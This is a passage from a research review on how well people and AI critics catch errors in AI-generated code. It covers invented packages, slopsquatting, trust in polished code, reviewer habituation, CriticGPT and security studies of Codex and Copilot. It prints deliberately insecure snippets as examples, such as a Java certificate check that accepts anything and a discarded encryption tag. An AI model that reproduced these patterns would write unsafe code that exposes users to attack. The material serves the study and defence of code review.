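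Zhuo and colleagues took real code from GitHub, hid a function's name or its arguments, and asked models to fill the gap. The 2024 version of GitHub Copilot restored the original Python function name in 63.7% of 3,000 cases. In a sample of the misses, the researchers classified 33% as invented names, 25% as real functions unsuited to the task and 27.3% as acceptable alternatives. The rest were redundant or incomplete. If the sample is typical, about 12% of all Copilot's answers were invented names and 9% were unsuitable functions. When Copilot had to supply the arguments, its most common fault in Python was leaving one out.

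Documentation reduces version errors but doesn't eliminate them. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 models on 270 library changes that were probably too recent for their training data. With only a short description of the change, the models tried to use the new feature in 74.64% of examples, and 42.55% of those attempts ran. With the full documentation, 66.36% of attempts ran. The models were older ones, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini. Newer models will know more recent versions, but libraries keep changing after any model's training ends, and a project may need an old version. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that failed a task involving an old version even though it could search the web. The task needed a mathematical function from a module that older versions of the machine-learning library PyTorch lack, so code for those versions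 has to use the equivalent in another library, SciPy.

### How often models invent packages

The best-known measurements come from Spracklen and colleagues' study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 with the same questions and five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models produced 199,840 answers, and in November Churilov checked the package names against PyPI and npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript.

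| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest rate per answer, largely because it gave no usable code for 31.51% of the questions. For all five models, the rate per mention was higher in Python than in JavaScript. The test did not cover agents that look up packages or try to install them, so it doesn't show how many invented names reach a pull request.

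The first versions of Churilov's study reported rates about a quarter higher, mainly because they counted correct import statements as errors when the import name differed from the package name, as with `cv2`. Reviewers who object to every import they can't find in a registry would raise the same false alarms.

The rate of invented packages also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 prompts to models that run on a user's own computer. The rate was 0% to 10% on routine coding prompts but 40% to 73% on prompts the researchers wrote to provoke such mistakes.

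Estimates for functions and parameters vary even more. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of responses, but the responses came from old or small models, including GPT-3.5 and Gemma 2 2B. Their count included every error of four general types, such as a wrong data type. On two of their three benchmarks, they traced more than a third of the sampled failures to unclear tasks.

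### When someone registers an invented name

An invented package is normally harmless, because the installation fails. But if an attacker has published a malicious package under the invented name, it installs without an error and the attacker's code can run. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting, a word that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

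The attack works because models invent the same package names repeatedly. Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a new user's first upload, although both block some names.

Few people seem to have registered the invented names so far. Of the 2,282 in Churilov's data, 25 (1.1%) had appeared in a registry about six months later. At least one of these packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers or people trying to keep the names from attackers may have registered some of them. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

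### Do hallucinated APIs escape review?

A common claim is that hallucinated APIs slip past reviewers because they look right. Researchers have mostly counted how often models invent names, not how often reviewers miss them, but it is easy to believe that people miss some when they rely on reading alone. Zhong and Wang's own paper contains an example. It presents an answer from GPT-3.5 as correct because the code handles its exceptions, but the code opens a file like this:

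```java
PrintWriter writer = new PrintWriter("f.txt", true);
```

Java's `FileWriter` accepts a file name followed by `true`, which means "add to the end of the file". The printed code passes the same arguments to `PrintWriter`, which has no such constructor, so a Java compiler would reject it. The code may be a shortened version of the model's answer, but either way two researchers studying API misuse missed the error.

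Automated checks usually run before a merge, and few invented names seem to get past both the checks and the reader. Yu and colleagues categorized 100 wrong patches that had passed the original tests. None of their categories was for invented names, though four patches fell under "others".

The people Tambon and colleagues surveyed rated most types of bug easy to diagnose. Gao and colleagues note that this was especially true in editors that check code as the programmer types. Some of that ease therefore comes from the editor, and someone reading the same code change on a web page may not have that help.

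The claim that hallucinated APIs escape review and reach finished software is probably wrong for most invented functions in a project that compiles its code or tests it well. It is more plausible for Python code that no test runs, and for misused functions, because a compiler accepts `np.abs` or an ignored `false`. New packages need separate attention even when every check passes. Half of the names that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so a successful installation shows only that someone has published a package under that name.

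## Why polished code can receive less scrutiny

Compilers and tests miss many logic errors, so readers have to find them. Many programmers suspect that tidy code makes readers less careful, and psychology offers several reasons why it might. Readers may treat tidiness as a sign of quality, mistake easy reading for understanding, or rely too heavily on automated systems, and their attention may slip when errors are rare. These ideas come from research outside programming, and the evidence that they apply to code is uneven.

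### Readability as a sign of quality

People can judge a message by examining its content or by using a rule of thumb, such as trusting an expert. According to the heuristic-systematic model, a theory of persuasion, people examine the content only until they feel confident enough to decide. In 1980 the psychologist Shelly Chaiken found that people who cared more about accuracy took longer to read an argument. Even a superficial sign of quality can make readers confident sooner. In the randomised experiment *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness*, both faults made online health information seem less trustworthy to laypeople.

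Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, who later wrote *Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (2020), first applied the model to code in 2017. Fifty-three professional programmers took part in supervised sessions and another 73 programmers took part online. They rated 18 Java classes (self-contained units of a Java program) from 1 (untrustworthy) to 7 (trustworthy) and decided whether they would use each one. All the classes compiled, and a heading described the source of each as "reputable" or "unknown". The researchers had removed all comments and made many of the classes less readable, for example with wrong indentation and misplaced braces, or less organised, for example with confusing control flow.

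| Version of the code | Trust, supervised | Trust, online | Seconds spent, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable source | 4.59 | 5.08 | 203 |
| Unknown source | 4.08 | 4.60 | 175 |
| High readability | 4.85 | 4.98 | 171 |
| Medium readability | 4.05 | 4.78 | 190 |
| Low readability | 4.11 | 4.76 | 207 |
| High organisation | 4.02 | 4.59 | 191 |
| Medium organisation | 4.49 | 4.93 | 169 |
| Low organisation | 4.50 | 5.00 | 208 |

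The times allow for differences in how much participants wrote about each class. Online, none of the three factors had an overall effect on time.

In one experiment, programmers trusted the most readable code more than the other versions and, in the supervised sessions, spent less time on it. They may have used readability as a shortcut for judging the code, but people also read tidy code faster, so less time doesn't necessarily mean less care. Trust fell when the layout broke the usual conventions, but hardly changed when the layout got even worse. The experiment compared normal code with less readable code, so it doesn't show that programmers place extra trust in unusually polished code.

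The results on source reputation show that programmers don't always spend less time reading code they trust more. They trusted code from a reputable source more but also spent longer on it, perhaps because they quickly gave up on code from an unknown source. In a later experiment with imitation open-source websites, 38 professional programmers also spent more time on code with a better reputation.

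The best-organised code got the lowest trust ratings, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Each combination of source, readability and organisation appeared in only one class, so the particular classes may have caused this result. One well-organised class was server code from an unknown source, and several participants didn't want server code from unknown sources.

In an eye-tracking study, *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, Willis, Jessup and colleagues (2024) found that programmers looked more often and for longer at code that had been altered to break conventions. Wrong capitalisation and misused declarations attracted the most attention. If broken conventions draw a reader's attention, conventional code gives no similar cue to a logic error such as the `+ 1` in the page-count function.

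The evidence on comments is mixed. In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, 51 programmers assessed repairs to C programs, some made by people and some by an automated repair tool. They trusted the human repairs more, but comments at the top of the code made no significant difference.

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, measured how much AI-generated code programmers adopted rather than how much they trusted it. Each of 173 participants first spent up to ten minutes on a JavaScript problem without help. They then received a solution from GPT-4, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked. The researchers compared each participant's submission with the model's code, ignoring comments. Participants who saw comments adopted more of the code. Expertise made no significant difference to adoption, and participants' stated attitudes to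 AI did not predict it.

All the solutions in this experiment were correct, so it was sensible to adopt them, and the results can't show whether comments lead people to accept errors. Comments might do this because they can repeat the same misinterpretation of the task as the model's code. For example, a comment above the faulty page-count formula could read "one more page for leftover items".

### When polish stops being informative

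Treating polish as a sign of quality can be reasonable. Suppose that 20% of changes are wrong, and that 80% of correct human changes are polished but only 40% of wrong ones are, because a programmer who is careless about layout is often careless about logic too. Out of 100 human changes, 64 are polished and correct and 8 are polished and wrong, so 8 of the 72 polished changes, or 11%, are wrong.

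A language model can write conventional code whether or not that code does what the task requires. Suppose 90% of its correct changes and 90% of its wrong changes are polished. The table shows what a reviewer would find in 100 correct changes and 100 wrong ones.

| | Polished | Wrong among the polished | Unpolished | Wrong among the unpolished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human changes | 72 | 8 (11%) | 28 | 12 (43%) |
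| AI changes | 90 | 18 (20%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |

With AI code, a polished change is still 20% likely to be wrong, so polish doesn't help the reviewer judge whether it is correct. A reviewer who relies on experience with human code will expect 11% and underestimate the risk by almost half. The effect on how many errors the reviewer catches could be larger. A reviewer who closely reads only the unpolished changes will see 12 of the 20 wrong human changes but only 2 of the 20 wrong AI changes.

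These numbers are hypothetical. If wrong AI code is slightly less polished than correct AI code, the true figure is somewhat below 20%. The argument requires only that polish is a weaker sign of correctness in AI code than in human code. AI code doesn't have to look better than human code, and *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found the two broadly comparable in overall readability.

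Spinellis says that people make mistakes for many reasons, such as a lapse of memory, overconfidence or an ambiguous specification, and that a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often spot these mistakes. In Spinellis's view, that difference in thinking helps less with a model's plausible-looking faults.

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, believe that reviewers missed duplicated code from AI agents because it looked plausible. For each pull request in one large Python project, they identified the new function most similar to an existing one. The similarity scores averaged 0.29 for AI agents and 0.15 for people, which suggests that agents more often rewrote code the project already had. Yet across 3,858 pull requests in many projects, reviewers' comments expressed less anger and disgust about AI changes than about human ones.

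The researchers conclude that the plausible look of AI code hides the duplication. This goes well beyond their data, because they didn't check whether reviewers had noticed the duplicates. Reviewers may have noticed them but seen little point in getting angry with a program.

### Easy reading and the feeling of understanding

People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. As Spinellis recounts, the original study tested how well students could explain devices such as a sewing machine, a can opener and a photocopier. The illusion is stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories. Reviewers need explanatory knowledge because they have to work out why code gives the right result. A smooth presentation may add to the illusion. *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive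 Penalties to Trustworthiness* cites research in which university students greatly overestimated how much they had learned from excellent lecturers.

The illusion matters in code review because, Spinellis argues, nothing in the process checks whether the reviewer has understood an AI-generated change. Reviewers have to judge their own understanding, and they may judge it by how easy the change feels. Spinellis also cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes, and concludes that junior programmers are at greater risk.

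This could happen with the page-count function. A reader who can explain the `+ 1` will feel that they understand the function and will see no sign that their explanation leaves out a case.

Reviewers don't have to prove that they understand a change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. This matters less for human-written code, because the author usually had to understand the code to make it work and the reviewer can ask the author about it. An AI-generated change may be merged without anyone having understood it.

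Spinellis draws on general psychology and doesn't report an experiment on code. The closest evidence concerns comments. According to Li and colleagues, Börstler and Paech found that even poor comments made programmers feel they understood code better. But Li and colleagues also cite work by Kolodziej in which comments helped people understand code faster and score higher on comprehension tests. Comments can apparently increase both real understanding and the feeling of it. To demonstrate an illusion of understanding, an experiment would have to measure both for the same code and find that the feeling rose more.

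### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. Spinellis summarises research from several safety-critical fields, which found that people who receive automated recommendations more often accept wrong suggestions (errors of commission) and overlook problems that the system didn't mention (errors of omission). A code reviewer, for example, might accept a needless duplicate function or fail to notice a missing test.

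The nearest equivalent in programming is an AI reviewer that comments on a change before a person looks at it. A respondent quoted in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that people would ignore other issues, assuming the bot would have reported them. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 46% of surveyed developers were concerned that overreliance on AI makes reviews shallower. Developers suggested solutions for the other serious problems of AI review, such as imprecise comments, but none for overreliance.

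*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-written reviews. The AI reviews redirected the experts' attention, and the experts found a larger number of minor issues but no additional severe ones. This result is expected if people look mainly at what the system flags. It would be evidence of errors of omission only if the experts had found fewer severe issues with the AI reviews than without them.

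People can also rely on automation too little. One developer in *Level Up!* said the first versions of a review bot produced so many useless comments that people ignored it. Programmers in the 2020 repair experiment trusted the automated repairs less than the human ones. But low trust doesn't rule out automation bias, because someone can rate AI code as untrustworthy and then approve it after a quick look.

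### When errors become rare

Experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth showed that people become worse at detecting a signal when they watch for it over a long period, an effect called the "vigilance decrement." Apart from this effect of time, reviewers can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, because they want more evidence before objecting.

Signal detection theory predicts the size of this shift for an ideal reviewer. The reviewer in the earlier example has a d' of 1.09, and a missed fault is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If one change in ten is faulty, the best threshold for this reviewer catches about 71% of the faults. If only one change in fifty is faulty, the best threshold catches about 16%. In 1,000 changes, the number of faults falls from 100 to 20, but the number missed falls only from about 29 to 17. Better code would therefore lower the hit rate even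 if the reviewer stayed as attentive and able as before, so a study has to separate this effect from a loss of vigilance.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for a decline in scrutiny among 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten AI pull requests on GitHub during the first seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general. The typical size of AI pull requests barely changed.

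The study favours habituation, meaning that reviewers checked less after repeated good experiences, mainly because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But the same pattern would appear if the code had improved, since people who find less to object to approve more and comment less. The agents did receive updates during the period, and reviewers may have learned to give them clearer tasks. The study did not measure code quality and acknowledges that it can't rule out improvement. Reviewers were also far from approving everything automatically, as only 42.4% of even the last tenth of reviews were approvals.

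Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) used the same data in *Beyond Lexical Metrics* to check whether the comments had become less substantive. They found no steady decline in the variety of words, the amount of technical detail or the share of comments that asked a question or requested a change. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments seem to have been about as specific as before. This makes habituation somewhat less likely, although a reviewer could write one careful comment and skim the rest of the change.

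### A theory from 3,100 practitioner documents

Other data from GitHub suggest that oversight has become stricter. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 50% of merged AI pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, the share had fallen to roughly the 14% typical of human pull requests. Both trends could be real, since a larger share of pull requests can get a review while each review becomes less thorough.

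Agarwal and colleagues also found that some of their results reversed depending on how they analyzed the data. For example, an analysis can treat the developer who asks an agent for a change as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author checking their own. The researchers decided they needed a causal theory, and looked for one in practitioners' writing.

The researchers collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and had a language model label the claims in a random sample of 3,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026. They then used these labels to build, largely by hand, a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. The theory appeared in July 2026.

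The theory is that reviewers read code less carefully when it looks correct, and so catch fewer problems. As one practitioner put it, "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Some practitioners also describe camouflage, in which a fault is hard to see because the code around it looks correct. Reviewers who have lowered their guard can catch more faults by reading more carefully, but even careful readers could miss a camouflaged fault.

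Reviewers who expect AI code to be wrong read it more closely, so they catch more errors but take longer. According to the theory, scepticism can therefore compensate for surface plausibility. Polished code makes people less sceptical, while seeing a model give different answers to the same request makes them more sceptical.

Many reviewers say they are sceptical of AI code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of these, 64.9% said they initially trust AI pull requests less than human ones, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving them. If some doubt remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI pull request and 19.4% a human one. If people act as they say, AI code might receive more scrutiny overall than human code, even if its polish reduces scrutiny. The theory gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so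 we can't use it to predict which would be larger.

Shallow reviews of AI code would not prove that polish was the cause, because the theory includes several other reasons for them. Agents produce more changes than people have time to read, and tired reviewers lose motivation. Reviewers may also struggle because no human author can explain why the code was written that way. A team with 200 AI pull requests to review might skim them even if the code looked unpolished.

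Agarwal and colleagues describe their theory as a proposal that has not been validated. They warn that their sources over-represent vocal early adopters, include vendors' marketing and may contain text written by AI. The size of the sample also adds less support than it seems to, because posts that repeat a popular belief about polished code are not independent observations.

### Trust and testimony are not missed errors

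Most of this evidence against polish doesn't measure missed errors, which is the main objection to it. The 2017 experiments measured trust and time, and the comments experiment measured how much correct code people adopted. The surveys and the 3,100 documents record what people believe about reviewing. A programmer who blames a missed bug on tidy code can't know whether they would have caught it in untidy code, and they never hear about bugs that nobody found.

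*Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness* notes that people often use rules of thumb without being aware of it and may explain their judgements wrongly afterwards. Reviewers may therefore be mistaken when they say that polish made them less careful, or that they check AI code more strictly.

A direct test would put the same fault into a tidy and an untidy version of a function, and include correct versions of both. If tidiness only makes reviewers more willing to accept code, they will catch fewer faults in the tidy versions but also reject correct code less often. If tidiness hides faults, reviewers will be worse at telling faulty code from correct code when both are tidy. Tidiness could also make them better at this, because they can spend less effort on the layout and more on the logic.

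In 2010, Albayrak and Davenport found that people inspecting code with poor indentation and naming reported more defects that weren't there. Programmers who object less often to tidy code may therefore be raising fewer false alarms, so a lower rate of objections isn't enough to show that they have stopped paying attention.

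## Experiments in which people look for errors in generated code

Some researchers have planted bugs in code and asked people to find or fix them. Others have let programmers work with an AI assistant and then checked the finished code for errors. Several of these experiments used models that are now obsolete, so they are more useful as evidence about people than about AI.

### Contractors who reviewed tampered code

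OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, so raters who miss an error may reward it. To test whether a model could help raters, the company trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers.

The contractors first had to create the bugs. They took answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly short pieces of Python, added a subtle error to each and described the error as if they had caught it in code review. They also tried each bug on an AI critic and were supposed to make it trickier unless the critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The paper illustrates the process with a function that makes n empty lists:

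```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]    # original

def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n                  # with the seeded bug
```

Both versions appear to return n separate empty lists. In the faulty version, every entry is the same list, so an item added to one appears in all of them. The faulty version would still pass a test that only counts the lists.

The illustration seems to contain a second error that nobody planted. The function `reverse_list`, next to `n_lists`, returns `input_list[:-1:]`, which drops the last item and leaves the others in their original order. The expression `input_list[::-1]` would reverse the list. The sample bug description covers only the shared lists. Since the study counted a catch only when a review mentioned the described bug, a reviewer who reported just the broken `reverse_list` would have received no credit.

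A second contractor then reviewed the tampered code. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, but declined only 4%. They took a median of about 50 minutes for each answer. Other contractors, who didn't know whether a person or a model had written a review, scored each review from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the known bug.

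CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the seeded bugs than the human reviewers did. The paper shows the detection rates only in a bar chart, without exact figures, but it does give percentages for raters' preferences. Raters preferred the models' reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time on code with seeded bugs, and they preferred CriticGPT's reviews 63% of the time on code with natural bugs. Raters also considered how accurate and concise a review was, so they didn't necessarily prefer the review that found more bugs.

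McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why people did worse, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments than the models, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

A reviewer who lists more suspected problems is more likely to include the real one. The models that invented more problems also tended to catch more bugs, and the human reviews contained far fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than the models' reviews. The humans may therefore have caught fewer bugs partly because they were more reluctant to object, like reviewer B in the earlier example, and partly because they were worse at seeing bugs. The study can't separate these causes, because all the code in its main comparison contained a known bug and a review could make any number of claims.

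One of the paper's examples shows both sides of this. The task was to open a file only if it lies inside the folder `/safedir`. GPT-4's solution included this check:

```python
if not absolute_file_path.startswith(absolute_safe_dir):
    raise FileAccessError(...)
```

CriticGPT pointed out that the function would open a file in the wrong folder, because the path `/safedir_old/passwords.txt` also starts with `/safedir`. It also listed as a problem that the function opens files only for reading, although the task didn't ask for anything else.

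The seeded bugs had been selected partly to fool models, which makes the models' advantage more impressive. But CriticGPT was trained mostly on code that contractors had tampered with in the same way. Ordinary ChatGPT had no such training in criticism and still beat the contractors. McAleese and colleagues are certain that some people could outperform the models, but describe their reviewers as representative of the experienced contractors OpenAI used.

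The result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. CriticGPT had access to only a single short answer. OpenAI later trained a code reviewer as part of gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max, and found that letting it search a whole repository and run code increased both the share of real problems it caught and the share of its objections that were correct.

In the 2024 study, contractors also wrote reviews starting from CriticGPT's draft. These reviews were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. The contractors often deleted comments from the draft but added comments less often, so most of the problems they considered probably came from the model.

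### Natural bugs in the same study

McAleese and colleagues also used a set of natural bugs. Human reviews of this code were more often comprehensive than reviews of the tampered code, and the bugs were less severe. But the set included only errors that an earlier rater had noticed and explained clearly. It left out any that everyone had missed, so it can't be used to measure how often people miss natural bugs.

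Another part of the study started with answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". CriticGPT checked them for problems, and contractors rechecked the answers in which it flagged one. In 24% of these cases, the contractors agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

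This suggests that a second unaided reader often misses what the first reader missed. However, the 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had objected to, while the 6% comes from a separate check, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the critiques helped. Contractors who read a critique might also have trusted it too much. Most of the tasks did not involve code.

The paper's appendix describes a more direct test of whether people can tell good code from bad. Contractors saw two model-written solutions to the same programming-contest problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one. They couldn't run the code. Reluctance to call code wrong doesn't affect the result, because the contractor knows that one program is wrong and has to choose. Signal detection theory predicts that a reviewer with the d' of 1.09 from the earlier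 examples would choose correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and the researchers could find sets of solutions that people struggled to tell apart. Critiques from an early model made no significant difference. The paper shows the accuracy only in a chart. The pairs weren't typical of generated code, because the researchers had to generate many solutions to get both correct and incorrect answers to such hard problems. Still, the contractors had to judge natural errors by reading alone, which few of the other experiments required.

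### Students who repaired seeded and natural bugs

The student experiment by Pădurean and colleagues is much larger. It took place in 2025 in an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland. As a take-home assignment, students described up to five tasks in plain language to GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, and needed to complete two of them for credit. The tasks ranged from counting the negative numbers in a list to adding binary numbers. The 917 participants produced 2,636 sessions, each covering one student's work on one task. Students responded to faulty code in 6,071 turns within those sessions.

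If a program failed the platform's hidden tests, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the platform tried to replace it with a faulty version. In about 7% of all turns, none of the model's five faulty versions was suitable, so the student received the correct program. Students therefore generally couldn't finish a task just by asking the model again and had to edit the code themselves.

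Most seeded bugs were small changes to the code. In one, `count += 2` replaced `count++`, so the program counted each negative number twice. Others reversed a comparison in a sorting function, swapped rows with columns, or started a binary addition with a carry of 1. Depending on the task, the model produced between 43 and 112 different bugs. The platform didn't tell students whether a bug was seeded or natural.

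Students could respond by editing the code or sending another prompt. The table covers sessions in which the model's first response contained a bug.

| | Seeded bug | Natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Students who edited first | 67.57% | 45.42% |
| Success after editing first | 92.22% | 63.33% |
| Students who prompted first | 31.46% | 51.71% |
| Success after prompting first | 87.74% | 43.30% |

The choice between editing and prompting explains little of the difference in success between natural and seeded bugs. If students had edited and prompted as often for natural bugs as they did for seeded ones, with the success rate of each action unchanged, their overall success with natural bugs would have risen only from 51% to 56%, still far below the 90% for seeded bugs.

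A high success rate after prompting doesn't show that students had found the bug. The study counted a prompt as successful if the model's next program passed the tests before the platform added a bug to it. After a seeded bug, the model had already solved the task once, so a student who just repeated the request might well have succeeded. Success after editing is better evidence that students fixed the bug, although they could test any number of edits before prompting again. They ran their edited code an average of 1.51 times for seeded bugs and 2.15 times for natural ones.

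Some of the natural bugs resulted from the student's own request. In one session, the student asked the model to reverse part of a list when the task was to sort it, and the model followed the request. The researchers also categorised a sample of students' follow-up prompts. After a natural bug in the first response, students most often corrected the function's inputs and outputs or added missing requirements. A student who failed to fix such a bug may have misunderstood the task, which is a different problem from being unable to find a mistake in code.

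Students had a warning and a failed test, so these rates measure how well they fixed errors much more than how well they noticed them unaided. The platform rejected any faulty version that passed the tests, so none of the seeded bugs met the definition of plausible-but-wrong code. We therefore can't infer from the 92% success rate after editing how many students would have noticed the doubled count if every test had passed.

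The students were less positive about the task than their success rate would suggest. About 52% agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and about 64% said they understood their own code better than AI-generated code.

### Errors that remained in submitted code

Reviewers usually read finished code, but in experiments on programming assistants, people accept, change or reject suggestions as they write. Researchers then examine the resulting code. The number of errors in it depends on how many were in the suggestions, how many the programmer added and how many the programmer caught.

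The best-known example is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which studied 47 people, mostly students, with 15% professionals. Of these, 33 could use OpenAI's Codex and 14 worked without AI. Everyone could search the web and knew that the tasks concerned security. They had up to two hours for problems in Python, JavaScript and C, including the `/safedir` task. The researchers read every solution and classified its security errors.

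On four of the five tasks in the analysis, people with Codex submitted insecure solutions more often than people without it. They were also more likely to believe that their code was secure.

McAleese and colleagues reprint one participant's solution to a task that asked for functions to encrypt and decrypt a message. The encryption half contains this line:

```python
c, _ = cipher.encrypt_and_digest(m)
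```

The function `encrypt_and_digest` returns the encrypted message and a tag, a short piece of data that shows whether anyone has altered the message. The code assigns the tag to an underscore, which discards it. A test that encrypts a message (given as bytes) and then decrypts it will still pass, because it gets the original back. But if an attacker changes the encrypted message in transit, the program that decrypts it cannot detect the change. A person wrote this solution, but a model could easily have made the same mistake.

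In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found much less difference between programmers with and without AI. They gave 58 students two weeks to complete 11 functions of a shopping-list program in C, with a set of basic tests to check their work. Half of the students received suggestions from a small Codex model. Three researchers then read the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from, and recorded the security weaknesses.

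Functions that passed the basic tests had an average of 2.24 severe weaknesses when students wrote them with Codex and 2.14 when students wrote them without it. Per line of code, the average was up to 22% lower for students with Codex. The researchers tested whether any increase in the rate per line with Codex was below 10%, a limit they had taken from medical trials. The evidence that it was below 10% was just statistically significant for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) and just missed significance for those that also passed the tests (p = 0.06).

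The count of two severe weaknesses in a working function is high partly because the researchers expected each function to check every pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) before using it, in case it pointed to nothing. A missing check of this kind was the most common weakness. Some programmers would leave that check to the code that calls the function.

Other weaknesses were more clearly errors. The program has to store the name of each item on the list, and there are two obvious ways to do it:

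```c
new_node->item_name = item_name;           // stores the address
new_node->item_name = strdup(item_name);   // stores a copy of the text
```

If the function stores only the address and another part of the program later releases that memory, the list entry points to text that may no longer exist. This is called a use-after-free error. The line that stores only the address is shorter and reads well, and the function still passes any test that leaves the original text in place. At least 24 of the 29 students with Codex had this error in their final code.

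For 17 of those 24 students, the error first appeared in a suggestion from Codex. The study's figures for each student add up to 230 suggestions that contained the error, of which the students accepted 53, or 23%. They did not necessarily detect the error in the other 77%, because Codex made a suggestion whenever a student stopped typing for three quarters of a second, and students could dismiss it without reading it by continuing to type. One student received 69 suggestions with the error, accepted five and had four copies of the error in the final program. The figures also leave out any student who avoided the error entirely.

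The researchers traced 63% of the 564 weaknesses in the Codex group's code to lines that students had written themselves and 36% to Codex's suggestions, some of which students had modified. Students who checked only the suggestions would therefore have overlooked most of the weaknesses. Students wrote 60% of the code, so their own lines were about as error-prone as the suggested ones.

The researchers also audited five programs that the same model had written without a student. The model's functions that passed the basic tests averaged 2.39 severe weaknesses, only slightly more than those of the students with Codex. This is weak evidence that the students did not catch most of the model's mistakes, since their code might otherwise have been much safer than the model's. The evidence is weak because only 18 of the model's functions passed the tests and the students had written most of their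 own code.

### Why the two studies differ

Perry and colleagues found that Codex made code less secure, while Sandoval and colleagues found little effect. The programming language may explain part of the difference. Sandoval and colleagues used only C, and Perry and colleagues describe the results of their one C task as mixed. They found clearer differences in Python and JavaScript tasks such as encryption and database access, where a secure solution depends on knowing which library function to use and how to use it.

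The studies also measured security differently. Perry and colleagues judged whether a whole solution was secure, while Sandoval and colleagues counted weaknesses. One extra mistake can make a secure solution insecure, but it hardly changes an average of two weaknesses per function. The students in the C study also had two weeks and a set of tests, while Perry's participants had at most two hours. Both studies were small enough that chance could have affected their results.

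Neither study shows how often people notice an error in a suggestion. Programmers who accept bad suggestions and fix them later get the same result as programmers who never receive bad ones. Programmers who start with a good prompt may submit secure code without checking anything.

### Professionals who judged their own code

A newer study, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), recruited only professionals, 44 freelance developers with at least a year of Java experience. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without AI. For each task, half of the developers had Copilot. All the developers had two hours in total, could search the web, and knew that the researchers would assess both correctness and security.

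One task was to connect to a server securely. A server proves its identity with a digital certificate, and the program has to check it. Programmers sometimes avoid connection errors by making the program accept any certificate. In Java, an empty method is enough:

```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String type) { }
```

Java treats the certificate as valid unless this method raises an error, which an empty method never does. The program connects to the right server, so it appears to work, but it would also connect to an attacker who impersonates that server. The other task was to read the number of unread messages in a Gmail account after getting the user's permission.

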